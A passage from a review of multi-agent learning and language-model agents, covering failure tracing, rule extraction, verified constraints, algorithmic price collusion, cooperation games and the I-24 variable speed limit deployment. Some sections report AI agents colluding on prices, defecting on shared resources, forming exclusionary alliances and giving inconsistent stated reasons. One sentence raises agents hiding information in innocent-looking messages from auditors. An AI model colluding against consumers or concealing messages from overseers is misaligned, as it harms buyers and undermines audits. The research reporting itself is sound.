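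Shefin and colleagues simulated failures by forcing one agent to take the actions it rated worst. In one run with five agents, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7, and the second stage correctly traced the problem back to agent 3. The table gives the results for MADDPG, one of the two training algorithms they tested. "Corrected" is the share of cases in which the first stage flagged an affected agent before the true source and the second stage then identified the true source.

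| Game | First stage correct | Corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |

In the StarCraft results, overall accuracy is lower than the roughly 95% we would expect if the second stage had fixed 70.8% of all first-stage errors. Either many of the errors were of another kind, or the second stage also overturned some correct answers.

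The method assumes that each failure has a single source, and its results depend on the chosen thresholds. It also needs fault-free runs for comparison. Valves 1 and 2 use their signal in every run, so the engineer would record the signalling as normal behaviour and the alarm would never go off. The method would also miss a wasteful or unequal equilibrium that any other group had settled into.

### Turning behaviour into rules

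The water engineer from the first section could search a list of written controls for the ones that affect a pipe. Researchers can use *inductive logic programming* to try to recover a list like that from a trained policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) choose the facts that rules may mention. They then record what the agents observe and do, translate each step into those facts, and have a program search for the shortest set of rules that fits.

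They applied this to two robots fetching shelves in a small simulated warehouse. Under one rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. This makes sense, since the robot needs to reach the shelf. Under another, a robot moves forward if it is carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere in view to the east. This rule is harder to understand and may reflect a coincidence in the recorded runs.

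The rules covered little of what the robots did. Veronese and colleagues measure the *activation rate*, which for a given action is

$$\frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules implied it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}$$

The rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even these figures may overstate how well the rules do, because the measure doesn't penalise them for also implying other actions, so a set of rules that implied every action at every step would score 100%.

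Veronese and colleagues also tested the rules outside the training setting. They compared the rules from the small warehouse, which had 32 shelves, with robots' behaviour in harder versions, including one with 80 shelves. The rules matched the behaviour less well, especially in the larger warehouses, although those for loading a shelf held up fairly well. In a second game, with two defenders and an attacker, the rules transferred better. They also kept changing after the agents' scores had levelled off, so a stable score doesn't mean that behaviour has stopped changing.

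The ideal rule for valve 2 would be "open if valve 1 has just shut". The program can find this rule only if the engineer includes valve 1's last action among the permitted facts.

Messages can be analysed in a similar way when they consist of separate symbols. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) studied a game in which a speaker sees an image and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick that image from a set. They trained ten speakers and ten listeners together. Their algorithm groups the messages by a property of the image, such as its shape, and finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same across all groups and keeps the remaining patterns as rules.

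On simple drawings of two shapes, the algorithm found 6 to 10 rules per speaker, depending on how the networks processed the images. In the version with 6 rules, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three carried some information about whether the shapes were filled, but nothing about where one shape was relative to the other. Listeners picked the right image only about 24% of the time, which may be partly because the messages contained so little information about the images.

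The agents communicated best on real photographs, where listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the algorithm's rules explained the least there. Similar messages hardly ever meant similar images. The algorithm still returned 12 to 25 rules per speaker, but for one speaker, each rule only matched a whole combination of symbols to a single property, such as skateboarding.

In the experiment with drawings, Vanderplaetse and colleagues also kept only the messages that made up at least 15% of a speaker's messages for a given combination of shapes. Leaving out rare messages makes the usual code easier to see, but in a water network, a message that valves send only when the plant is almost empty could be the most important one.

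### Limiting behaviour without explaining it

An operator who can't explain a policy can still restrict what it may do. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, developed a method called Assured MARL for this purpose, and tried it on simulated tasks such as patrolling rooms while avoiding radiation. It has four stages:

1. The engineer lists the goals, costs and dangers, and states the safety requirements.
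2. The engineer builds a simplified model that keeps only what matters for those requirements. It might record which room a robot is in, but not its exact position.
3. A verification program searches the model for plans that provably meet the requirements.
4. The agents train normally, but without access to actions that conflict with the chosen plan.

For the water plant, the model could include an inflow of 0.055 units per step and a draw of 0.025 for each open valve. Suppose the verified rule allows at most two valves to open when the level is below 0.1. At or above 0.1, four open valves lower the level by 0.045 per step. Below 0.1, the level rises by at least 0.005 per step. The plant therefore can't run dry, whatever the networks have learned.

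According to Riley, the guarantee holds only if the agents have enough time to learn and the engineer's knowledge is accurate. That knowledge doesn't have to be complete, but it must cover everything relevant to the goals and safety requirements. For example, if the model leaves out a leak of 0.01 units per step, the level falls by 0.005 per step when two valves are open, and the plant can run dry even though every valve obeys the rule.

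The rule also doesn't address the signal. Valves 1 and 2 can keep taking more than their share as long as the plant never empties. The engineer could also require that all sectors receive similar amounts, but only if they thought to do so.

### Recorded runs and new partners

The rule "valve 2 opens one step after valve 1 shuts" describes the recorded runs and also predicts what valve 2 will do with a new partner. If the engineer replaces valve 1, valve 2 should still open one step after the replacement shuts, even when it shuts because the plant is nearly empty. The engineer can write this prediction down before making the swap. If valve 2 responds to something else, such as the water level, the prediction will fail.

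The published experiments offer little evidence of this kind. Veronese and colleagues changed the warehouse but not the robots' partners. Shefin and colleagues came closer by making one agent behave in ways its teammates had not met in training, but they tested whether the method could find the source of the trouble, not whether it could predict how a team would react. Vanderplaetse and colleagues paired every speaker with every listener, but all the agents had trained in the same population. Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues mainly interpreted recorded battles. At present, the evidence better supports using these methods to form hypotheses about a group than to predict its behaviour.

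Most of the tests also use small games, with a few agents that share a single reward. In StarCraft, all units on a team win or lose together, so no unit has a reason to exploit the others. Each valve has its own reward, and two of the valves gain at the expense of the other two. A correct explanation of how agents coordinate may still leave out this conflict.

The payoff table from EGTA shows that neither valve gains by giving up the signal alone, so there is little reason to expect further training to remove it. The engineer could also train a new policy for valve 3 and find that it gains by opening as soon as valve 1 shuts. A probe of valve 2 would reveal neither fact. But EGTA depends on what happens in the simulated runs. Suppose valve 2 has also learned to stay open for a long time after valve 1 shuts three times in a row. If valve 1 never does this in the simulations, what valve 2 has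 learned has no effect on the payoffs, though an engineer who tries unusual inputs on valve 2's network might discover it.

Once the engineer understands the signal, they could try to remove it by hiding valve 1's actions from valve 2 and retraining. Valve 2 could still learn to detect when valve 1 shuts by observing the water level, because shutting valve 1 keeps 0.025 more units in the plant at that step. The engineer would therefore have to examine the new policies and estimate their payoffs again.

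## Pricing algorithms and language-model agents

The four valves in the water study existed only in simulation, but sellers already use programs to set prices, and companies are starting to use groups of language models to plan, negotiate and share resources. Pretorius and colleagues' concern applies to these agents too, because a group of them can settle into a harmful pattern even when nothing malfunctions. Analysts can also apply EGTA to them, but they have to redefine what counts as a strategy, and sometimes who the players are.

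### Two sellers and a temptation

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, applied EGTA to programs that set prices. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. With prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells

$$d_1=\frac{e^{8-4p_1}}{e^{8-4p_1}+e^{8-4p_2}+1}$$

and earns $(p_1-1)d_1$. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller.

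If both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. But if one seller stays at 1.92, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit to 0.41 and cuts the first seller's to 0.20. This is a prisoner's dilemma if played for a single round, but over many rounds a seller can answer a price cut with cuts of its own, so high prices may last. Programs can learn to keep prices high even if nobody has agreed to do so, which economists call *algorithmic collusion*.

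Luo and colleagues measure it with an index that runs from 0% at the competitive profit $\bar r^N$ to 100% at the monopoly profit $\bar r^M$:

$$\text{collusion index}=\frac{\bar r-\bar r^N}{\bar r^M-\bar r^N}$$

An average profit $\bar r$ of 0.28 gives 50%.

In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning programs took about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude, or about 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues therefore ask what happens if sellers train their programs beforehand and then run them against an unfamiliar opponent for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at the same rate.

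### What a pricing strategy consists of

In their game, a seller chooses what kind of pretrained policy to start with and how fast the program should keep learning. They ran 500 training games with two Q-learning programs each and kept the 1,000 resulting policies. They then scored each policy twice, once with its training partner and once against an opponent that plays a best response to it.

| Kind of policy | Profit with its training partner | Profit against a best response |
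|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third |

Two classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrate the difference between the last two kinds. A player that always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner, but anyone who knows its strategy will defect every time. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so the best response to it is to keep cooperating.

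A seller has ten strategies, counting versions with different learning speeds and a randomly initialised policy for comparison. Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each strategy, simulated every pairing from 100 starting points, and repeated this with 40 sets of draws. Each entry in the payoff table is an average over many policies of the same kind. Averaging keeps the table small but hides how much the outcome depends on the particular policy a seller gets.

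Continued learning is necessary because most pairs of separately trained policies earned less than the competitive profit when neither kept learning. Like the agents that had settled on opposite codes, these policies worked only with the partners they had trained with.

### When collusion is an equilibrium

When both sellers have a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both use colluding policies that learn fast, and their collusion index reaches about 70%. In another, each seller uses this strategy about half the time and a robustly colluding policy otherwise, and the index is about 50%. The payoff table lists an average profit of 0.28 for the first equilibrium, which corresponds to an index of only about 50%. The 70% figure is a running average over 100 rounds, so the gap probably reflects lower profits earlier in the run, while the programs were still adjusting.

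Collusion is weaker with 3,000 rounds than with 10,000, because sellers have less time to adapt and mostly choose robust policies that barely learn. The index in that equilibrium is roughly 20%, calculated from the published payoffs. Collusion also falls if both sellers have a lower cost of 0.8, because undercutting is then more tempting.

If only one seller has the lower cost, it mostly picks a less collusive policy and profits from its advantage. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion doesn't persist in this case. Their table suggests a weaker conclusion, because the two sellers' average profit is still about a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had found profits 76% of the way there with even more unequal costs, but they gave both sellers identical algorithms. The comparison supports letting sellers choose their strategies, because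 an outcome that depends on both using the same settings may not last once either can choose different ones.

The study also shows that leaving out strategies can change the equilibrium. When Luo and colleagues added intermediate learning speeds, the fast colluding policy was no longer in the equilibrium they report, although a seller using it would lose only about 0.003 per round. The new equilibrium uses robustly colluding policies and has an index of around 40%.

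Programs based on UCB, a rule that favours prices with good past results or few trials, colluded more than the Q-learning programs. But when Luo and colleagues added one randomly initialised Q-learning strategy to the UCB table, sellers chose it 48% of the time in equilibrium, although most pretrained Q-learning policies had easily exploited it. A regulator who tested only one family of algorithms could therefore misjudge which programs sellers would want to use.

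### Language models as sellers

Luo and colleagues then let language models set the prices. A prompt gave each model the rules, recent prices and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round. They varied the model (two options), the history of earlier play in the prompt (four options) and a sentence of strategic advice (three versions), which made 24 strategies and 300 possible pairings. They analysed six of these strategies, all based on GPT-5-mini, which left 21 pairings. With 40 runs of 50 rounds for each pairing, this still took about 84,000 model calls. To save money, they allowed only four prices.

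Two of the six strategies supported collusion. One gave the model a history of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other gave it a history of play against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy and no advice. Based on average payoffs, the stable arrangement was for one seller to use each of these two strategies, with both sellers earning 0.31, or about 76% on the index. GPT-5-mini without a history mostly charged the competitive price. All six strategies used the same underlying network, so an analyst who treated "GPT-5-mini" as a single strategy would have missed the difference between competition and collusion.

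### Cooperation by instruction

The labels in a Schelling diagram can also come from the prompt. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value and regrowth depend on its colour and ripeness. The rules stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents carry notes from one trial to the next.

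For the diagrams, GPT-6-Luna played all five agents, with zero to five of them as cooperators. Their prompts differed only in one paragraph, which told cooperators to care about the whole group and be willing to give up some of their own score, and told defectors to care only about their own. In OpenHarvest, defecting earned more than cooperating however many of the others cooperated, so there was both fear and greed. OpenCleanup had greed without fear, because a lone cooperator that cleans the river gets some apples, while a group of defectors gets very few.

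This way of labelling has a clear advantage over the earlier ones because the agents have the same network and abilities, and anyone can read what separates them. Hughes and colleagues had to remove some agents' ability to clean, and Leibo and colleagues trained their two kinds of agent in different environments.

But as with labels based on reward schemes, an agent may not behave as its label suggests. The defectors' prompt doesn't forbid cleaning, and a willing cooperator may never discover the right tools. To check, an analyst would have to count the waste each kind of agent removes. The instruction also affects payoffs directly. If a cooperator earns less, that may be partly because the environment penalises cooperation and partly because the agent is obeying an instruction to put the group first.

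A valve could move from restraint to overuse through further training on its own reward, but a language-model agent doesn't choose its own prompt. The diagram therefore shows what the person who writes the prompt would gain by choosing the other paragraph. Different wording could produce different curves, and Guo and colleagues tried only one pair of roles, with one model and three sets of hidden rules.

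### What the models did without assigned roles

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five copies of the same model. In the main experiments, each agent was told only that its own score counted. No team kept the orchard in OpenHarvest alive for a whole trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the others.

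In OpenCleanup, they tracked how widely each team shared the cleaning with the *effective number of cleaners*:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. If two agents do half each, the number is 2. If one does 80% and the other four do 5% each, it is about 1.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can mean sensible specialisation or free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also compared total cleaning. It stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, along with their scores. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less.

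Teams that mixed five models behaved differently in the two games. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as early as it had with the weaker models. A model's behaviour among its own copies thus did not reliably predict its behaviour alongside other models.

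### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) changed how the group makes decisions. Their agents harvest a shared stock for up to six cycles. In some groups, candidates propose policies at the start of each cycle and the other agents vote. The winner's policy then guides the harvest and the discussion that follows. Prompts give the candidates personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive.

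Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in groups of 8 or 20, groups with an elected leader harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without one. The table gives the results for eight copies of GPT-4o prompted to be honest.

| Group | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Runs that lasted all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
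| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |

Here a good permanent leader did better than elections. Faulkner and colleagues report an advantage for elections over fixed leaders because their average for fixed leaders includes bad ones. Voters rarely chose competitive candidates, so elections helped mainly by protecting groups from being stuck with a competitive leader.

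The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret. In an elected group of eight, four agents are candidates, who also harvest. Altruistic candidates take little for themselves, so some of the improvement may come from their low harvests rather than from leadership. The prosocial leader's result is stronger evidence that leadership itself helps, because only one agent in that group has a special personality.

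The type of dilemma may explain why a shared policy was so effective. In the payoffs Faulkner and colleagues use to show that their game is a social dilemma, an agent that overharvests among cooperators gains a little at first but loses more when the stock collapses. This is fear without greed, a kind of problem Schelling thought people could solve if they all expected each other to switch. An election result can create that expectation, but it might help much less in OpenHarvest, where agents gained by defecting even among cooperators.

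### Whether a group is more than its members

When ten language models solve a task together, an observer may not know whether they are coordinating or working independently. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for coordination by measuring *synergy*, the information that several agents provide together but none provides alone.

Suppose two valves open and shut at random, and a pump runs on the next step only if exactly one of them is open.

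| Valve 1 | Valve 2 | Pump on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | Off |
| Open | Shut | On |
| Shut | Open | On |
| Open | Open | Off |

Someone who sees both valves knows whether the pump will run, but someone who sees only one can do no better than guess. The pair provides one bit of information that neither valve provides alone, so the synergy is one bit. If the valves instead always moved together and the pump ran whenever they were open, either valve alone would provide that bit, making it *redundant*.

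Riedl's calculation splits what two agents' present behaviour $X_i$ and $X_j$ reveals about a later state $T$ into four parts:

$$I(\{X_i,X_j\};T)=\text{unique}_i+\text{unique}_j+\text{redundant}+\text{synergy}$$

For the pump, the four parts are 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the experiments, $T$ is what the same two agents do next. Riedl also tests whether the group's total error predicts its own future better than the separate agents do, and compares the results with data shuffled to remove any coordination between particular agents.

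The agents play a game in which each guesses a number, and the guesses should add up to a hidden target. The group then learns only whether the total was too high or too low. If it was too high and ten agents each cut their guess by 5, the total drops by 50 and may end up too low. They do better if they respond differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus advice to think about what the others might do.

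Corrected estimates of synergy were above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the test of the group's error, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so the test would be of little use to an operator assessing one group.

The advice to think about others had a clearer effect. The combined behaviour of three agents predicted the group's future error only in that condition, where agents also took on more distinct roles. The measure detected a different way of working together, but the groups didn't solve the task significantly more often. Riedl also found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both tended to do better.

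### Price rises and alliances

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for fifteen risks in small simulations. In one, three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could message each other. No prompt mentioned coordination. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when the prompt also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona. They suggest that the persona made collusion more likely, but with only five runs per prompt, a gap this large would occur about one time in six even if the last two prompts had the same true rate of collusion.

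In a second experiment, agents A, B and C queue for a computer. Each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only 20 cheap hours are available. An agent that finishes a stage may move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A did this after its first stage, always to help C. When the favour was free, A and C tended to help each other and use up all 20 hours, so B could not finish.

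Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and it was bad for B. But if nobody had used the favour, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the higher price. Two jobs were therefore completed with the alliance, whereas none would have been completed under the ordinary queue. With a fee of \$80 per favour, A finished but C did not. The fee reduced both monopolisation and the number of completed jobs, so the right remedy depends on whether the operator cares more about equal access or total output.

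In other experiments, groups followed a majority or an apparent authority rather than better evidence, even when a moderator had initially opposed the majority view. Agents did worse when their assigned roles were partly specified than when the roles were very clear or very vague. Huang and colleagues also report that warnings in the prompt often failed to stop harmful behaviour when agents still gained from it. These experiments show that such failures can happen, but five or six runs per condition are too few to show much about how often.

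### One model with many clients

The analyses so far treat each agent as a player. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) consider people or programs that all take advice from a few models. If thousands of clients follow the same model's instructions, changing the model changes how they all behave. Shaki and colleagues therefore treat the models as the players and assume that each tries to maximise its clients' total payoff.

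The report's first game between two valves shows what difference this makes. Two valves that hold back earn 3 each, and two that draw freely earn 1 each. If only one draws freely, it earns 4 and the other 0. Suppose that a large population of valves meets in random pairs, and one model advises a share $p$ of them. If the model switches all its clients from drawing freely to holding back, they gain 2 whenever they meet each other and lose 1 whenever they meet anyone else. Holding back is therefore better if

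$$2p-(1-p)>0$$

which means that $p$ must exceed one third. With ten models of equal size, every client draws freely and earns 1. With two models that have 60% and 40% of the clients, everyone holds back and earns 3. Neither the valves nor their payoffs have changed, only the number of players.

A large share of the clients can also be a disadvantage. If one model has 90% of the clients and the other has 10%, the larger model advises its clients to hold back, and the smaller model advises its clients to exploit them. The larger model's clients earn 2.7 on average, and the smaller model's earn 3.7. Shaki and colleagues prove a similar result for prisoner's dilemmas in general when one model is large enough. But in a game where clients win by joining the majority, the larger model's clients do better.

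None of this happens if each model advises only one side of the game, such as buyers but not sellers. The equilibria are then the same as those of the ordinary game.

Having fewer players makes the analyst's table smaller. Twenty interchangeable agents with three policies have 231 profiles, but if two models each choose one policy for ten agents, there are only nine. Regret must also be measured differently, as what a model would gain by changing its advice to all its clients. A test that changes one agent at a time could find a gain from defecting, although no player would choose to make that change.

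The prediction is much weaker when the same models play repeatedly. Shaki and colleagues prove that almost any outcome can then be an approximate equilibrium, provided that each model's clients get more than the model could guarantee them on its own. These outcomes include full cooperation, which would be welcome among models controlling valves in the same plant but not among models setting prices for different sellers.

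Today's models mostly try to help their own user, as Shaki and colleagues acknowledge. A model that advises each client solely in that client's interest would recommend drawing freely, whatever its market share. The copies of Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenSocialJax didn't act as a single player either. Some stopped holding back because they expected the other copies to take the apples. The number of players thus depends on both what the provider trains the model to achieve and how many clients it has.

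Shared training may have a similar effect on prices. When Luo and colleagues paired policies that had trained together, the collusion index could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. They excluded such pairs from their main analysis, but two sellers that buy pricing programs from the same vendor might resemble those pairs more than the ones in the table.

### Readable agents and unreliable explanations

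Language-model agents leave an analyst much more to read than the valves do. In OpenHarvest, Claude agents that had stopped holding back wrote notes such as "Apples held back mostly go to others". To find the same idea in a valve's 64 memory values, an analyst would need a probe and a good guess about what to look for.

But a note that gives a reason doesn't prove that the reason caused the behaviour. In the computer queue, A gave different reasons for the same action, sometimes explaining its help for C as "creating an ally" and sometimes as a way to unsettle its competitors without giving anything up. Guo and colleagues use the agents' notes to explain why cooperation declined, but don't test whether changing the notes would change the behaviour. An analyst could test this by replacing the note about lost apples with a neutral one, restarting the trial from the same point and seeing whether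 the agent waits for regrowth. This is easier than overwriting a concept inside a trained network, because the notes are already in words. But the test would cover only the reasons that agents write down. Agents could also hide information in innocent-looking messages, which is another of Huang and colleagues' fifteen risks and a compliance problem for anyone who audits them.

Results are also fragile because prompts are easy to change. In one of Faulkner and colleagues' settings, with three self-interested candidates out of four, GPT-4o groups survived for 3.9 cycles when the prompt asked for honesty and 1.8 when it allowed deception. Retraining a valve takes hours, but an operator can change a language-model agent with one sentence, and a provider can change it by replacing the model. Luo and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier finding that language models collude without any history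 of play, because the original models were no longer available. A payoff table for such agents needs to specify the exact model and prompt, and treat a new version of either as a new strategy.

One way to avoid this is to have the language model write its strategy as a program, as in the *Code-Space Response Oracles* method. The program's behaviour doesn't depend on how later prompts are worded, and simulations no longer need a model call for every move. An engineer can also search the program for a threshold, as with the written controls in EPANET.

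An analyst who can read a program still can't tell from it alone what a group of programs will do. Suppose two sellers each submit the rule "charge what the other charged last time". If both start at the monopoly price of 1.92, or both at the competitive price of 1.47, they stay there. If one starts at each price, they swap prices every round. An analyst can work out these outcomes from the code and the starting prices, but with longer programs or more sellers, simulation may again be the only practical way to find out.

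## What operators and auditors check in practice

In March 2024, Tennessee's transport department began using learned controllers to set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, a congested highway near Nashville. Overhead signs stand about half a mile apart, 34 in one direction and 33 in the other, and each has its own agent. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour, so that drivers slow down before they reach a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first system of its kind on a real road. The system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

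In 2020 Pretorius and colleagues gave transport as an example of safety-critical work that groups of learning agents might one day do. Such groups now do this work on this highway, and several evaluations record what people check once a group is in service.

### From the simulator to the road

All 67 agents run the same neural network. Each receives the speed and density of traffic near its own sign and the next sign upstream, plus the limit that the next agent downstream has just chosen. The agents choose in order, starting furthest downstream, so the limits can step down towards a queue. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic and favours smooth slowdowns and high limits on a clear road.

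Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch. For an hour, heavy traffic met a busy on-ramp and formed a queue. Traffic then halved so the queue could clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, though they also slowed the cars behind them. The researchers then tested the policy with 34 agents on a simulation of the whole westbound route, with several bottlenecks and different levels of compliance.

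A policy that scores well in simulation can still break the rules of the road. The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when the signs warn of slowing traffic. The reward encourages this but can't guarantee it, so the software *masks* invalid actions. Before an agent chooses, it removes every limit $a$ for which

$$a>a_{\text{down}}+10$$

where $a_{\text{down}}$ is the choice of the next agent downstream. If that is 40, the agent can choose only 30, 40 or 50. Three written rules, called safety guards, then correct the result where necessary.

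| Guard | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | A limit of 30 or 70 that is far from the actual speed of traffic | The agent chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 43, and the sign shows 50 |
| Maximum limit | A limit above the legal maximum for that stretch | The agent chooses 70 where the maximum is 55, and the sign shows 55 |
| Debounce | One sign that is higher than the signs on both sides | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

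The traffic control centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them. For about two months before the launch, the policy ran on live traffic data without controlling the signs. New versions go through about a month of similar testing, followed by an acceptance test against a checklist. The team had taken 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

### How often anything overrode the policies

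Zhang and colleagues state that up to 98% of the policy's decisions reached the road without correction by a guard. This figure covers the whole day and excludes six signs in each direction that have a lower legal maximum. The table gives the share of uncorrected decisions with and without those signs.

| Direction | All signs, all day | Signs with a maximum of 70, all day | Signs with a maximum of 70, peak hours |
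|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 87.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Most corrections happened at the signs with a lower legal maximum. Training had treated all the signs as identical, so the agents kept choosing 70 where the law allows only 55 or 65. This gap between the simulator and the field was harmless because engineers knew about it and had written a guard.

Averages over the whole day overstate how well the policy performs, since almost any controller would show 70 mph on an empty road at night. In peak hours, when the signs matter most, guards corrected 7% of decisions westbound and 13.5% eastbound, even at the ordinary signs. The figures also count masked decisions as the policy's own. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often masking removed the limit the network would have chosen, so it is unclear how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule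 without masking.

There is much less evidence about overrides by staff. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) evaluates the wider software that runs the signs and also suggests responses to incidents. It concludes that staff rarely changed or ignored the software's suggestions, but this rests on interviews with four people, not on a count. In the published answers, only one operator discusses the quality of the suggestions, and that part of the interview covers the months up to 8 March 2024, when written rules still set the limits.

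### Two ways to measure a warning

The controllers rely on roadside radar, which reports average speeds. On one stretch of about four miles, 276 cameras also track individual vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues used that data as an independent check. Whenever a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two signs, they looked at whether the sign it had just passed was showing 30.

| Controller | Data it received | Data used to judge it | Slowdowns with a correct warning |
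|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% |
| Written rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% |

The learned controller missed 2% of slowdowns according to its own sensors, but more than 11% according to the cameras. The same policy missed only 6% when it received the camera data, so about half of the misses came from the coarse radar data. An operator who monitors a controller using only the data the controller receives will overlook whatever that data leaves out.

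The comparison with written rules is the best evidence in favour of the learned policies, because both controllers processed the same traffic. The learned controller reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the rules. The control centre's log lagged by more than nine minutes, and some staff now take an unusual drop in the limits to mean there has been a crash. However, the test of warnings covered only seven signs on 15 weekday mornings. The written rules were not controlling the signs at the time, so they were responding to traffic that the learned controller had already influenced.

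### Where the 26% and the 14% come from

Zhang and colleagues report that the variable speed limits reduced the crash rate by 26%. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits*, a summary posted in July 2026, gives a reduction of 14%. Both figures compare the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after, although the summary's subtitle refers to a year and a half of data.

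| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the signs were active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While the signs were inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A sign is active when it shows less than its maximum. There were no signs the year before, so the evaluators ran that year's radar data through the algorithm to work out when a sign would have been active. A secondary crash is one that follows from an earlier incident, for example when a driver runs into the resulting queue.

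The 14% is the change in the first row. Zhang and colleagues do not show how they calculated their 26%, but they probably added the 14% fall to the 12% rise, assuming that crashes would otherwise have become more common at all times. Adding the percentages slightly overstates the effect. If crashes with active signs had also risen by 12%, there would have been 20.7 a month, and the actual figure of 15.8 is 24% lower.

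Neither figure describes all crashes on the highway, although the federal summary's title refers to a 14% reduction on the corridor. The monthly total hardly changed. That may still have been a good result, because traffic grew by 6.6%, and Castro and Barbour report that crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two other highways near Nashville. But the calculation depends on sorting the crashes correctly, and the effect would disappear if the reconstruction of the first year wrongly put three crashes a month in the active row.

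Chance could also explain some of the fall. If crashes happen independently, a change at least as large as the one in the first row would occur about one time in eight even if the underlying risk stayed the same. The halving of secondary crashes is much too large to attribute to chance. But incomplete records may make the fall look smaller than it was. Over about five months, the control centre logged only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected. Its detection improved after the signs went live, so the second year's count probably includes some crashes that staff would previously have missed.

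Gu and Han (2025), at the University of Tennessee, did a separate evaluation for the state, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 13.8% fewer secondary crashes after the signs went live. They also found 18.1% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, whereas Castro and Barbour found 6% more in their longest comparison. Another federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.1% as the fall in all crashes. Gu and Han warn that the state keeps crash data in several databases and that nobody fully understands the differences between them.

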